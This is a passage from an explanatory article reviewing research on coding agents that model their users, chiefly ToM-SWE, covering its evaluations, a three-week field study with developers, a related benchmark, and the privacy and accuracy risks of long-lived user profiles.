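Only the guidance from all the developers improved results significantly compared with no guidance (p = 0.003). A developer's own guidance did no better than a stranger's, which suggests that general advice about working with developers produced the improvement. Huang and colleagues also tested personal guidance with eight combinations of models. It raised the average score in six, but only one difference was significant (p = 0.031). With eight tests, there is about a one in three chance of at least one significant result even if the guidance has no effect.

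These results make it doubtful that ToM-SWE's gain of 42 points would carry over to real developers with messier histories, but they don't contradict ToM-SWE directly. Huang and colleagues' agent received one fixed page at the start, whereas ToM-SWE's partner searches the history for whatever the current task needs. Huang and colleagues found that personal guidance helped more when the history included several sessions related to the task, which favours searching. Their test set was also small, with 42 sessions in each split.

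### Seventeen developers and 174 suggestions

Seventeen professional developers also used ToM-SWE for three weeks on real work of their own choosing. In 209 sessions, the partner made 174 suggestions, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping a change small. The developers accepted 74.1% as they were and 12.1% with changes, for a total of 86.2%.

Some of the comments support the idea behind the system. One developer wrote that spelling out rules already in earlier conversations helped. The suggestions worked best when a request was somewhat vague but had enough technical context, and acceptance dropped sharply when there was almost no information to work from. The partner's confidence was a useful guide to whether a suggestion would succeed. It was typically 90% to 95% for successful suggestions and often around 70% for those that failed.

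The study had no comparison group, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the developers became more productive. Acceptance is also a weak test of the user model, because most developers would accept a suggestion to add tests, whoever it came from. Comparing these suggestions with ones based on someone else's profile, as Huang and colleagues did, would have shown how much the developers' own histories contributed.

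### Preferences are not beliefs

ToM-SWE models only part of what theory of mind usually covers. Its sample profile describes a senior developer who likes short answers, wants questions asked at the start and always writes tests first. *Mind Modeling* (2026) distinguishes such preferences from a model of the user's mind, which would hold explicit guesses about what the person currently believes, wants and knows, and revise those guesses as evidence comes in. Such a model would treat preferences as evidence about the person's state of mind rather than as its main content.

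ToM-SWE infers what a developer is trying to achieve, so it can reduce goal mismatches. But its published profiles don't record what the developer has seen or what they think the agent has done, so it has no direct way to notice that a developer wrongly believes a feature is finished. The PocketOS agent also could not have learned which database was on the volume from a profile of Crane, and needed to check with Railway.

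Remembering a preference doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it, just as answering questions about a partner's beliefs didn't guarantee acting on them in the simulated house. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) tested recent models with simulated users who state their requirements during the work. For example, a shop owner may be unable to install software, or a student may want an explanation of the repair. An agent passes a task only if it solves the programming problem and meets every requirement. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 48% of the tasks. These tasks are harder than ordinary work, because the researchers looked for problems that a reference agent could solve without the user's requirements but not with them. Still, the agents were told the requirements and didn't have to guess them.

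### What a lasting profile reveals

A user model that lasts for months is more sensitive than one that exists only during a short task. ToM-SWE stores whole conversations and guesses about the developer's emotions. An employer could use these records to see who gets frustrated or needs the most help. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such models could enable manipulation or unauthorised surveillance. They recommend explicit consent, openness about what the system stores, short retention, limited access, and a way for users to delete their data.

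They also suggest keeping the memory on the developer's own machine while the coding agent runs elsewhere, which is possible because the two agents are separate. But the partner's suggestions go into the coding agent's context, so anything personal in them still leaves the machine.

The field study doesn't reconcile two statements about its data. Zhou and colleagues write that they collected no code or specific dialogue from the 17 developers, for privacy reasons. But in an appendix they describe using a language model to summarise the same 209 sessions. They instructed it to keep each message close to its original wording and to label the developer's emotions.

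Deletion also matters for accuracy. If the partner mistakes a one-off request for a lasting preference, the error can affect every later session. Correct preferences can also go out of date. In the field study, developers could reject a bad suggestion before the coding agent acted on it. To stop the same suggestion from coming back, they would also need to see and correct the entry behind it.
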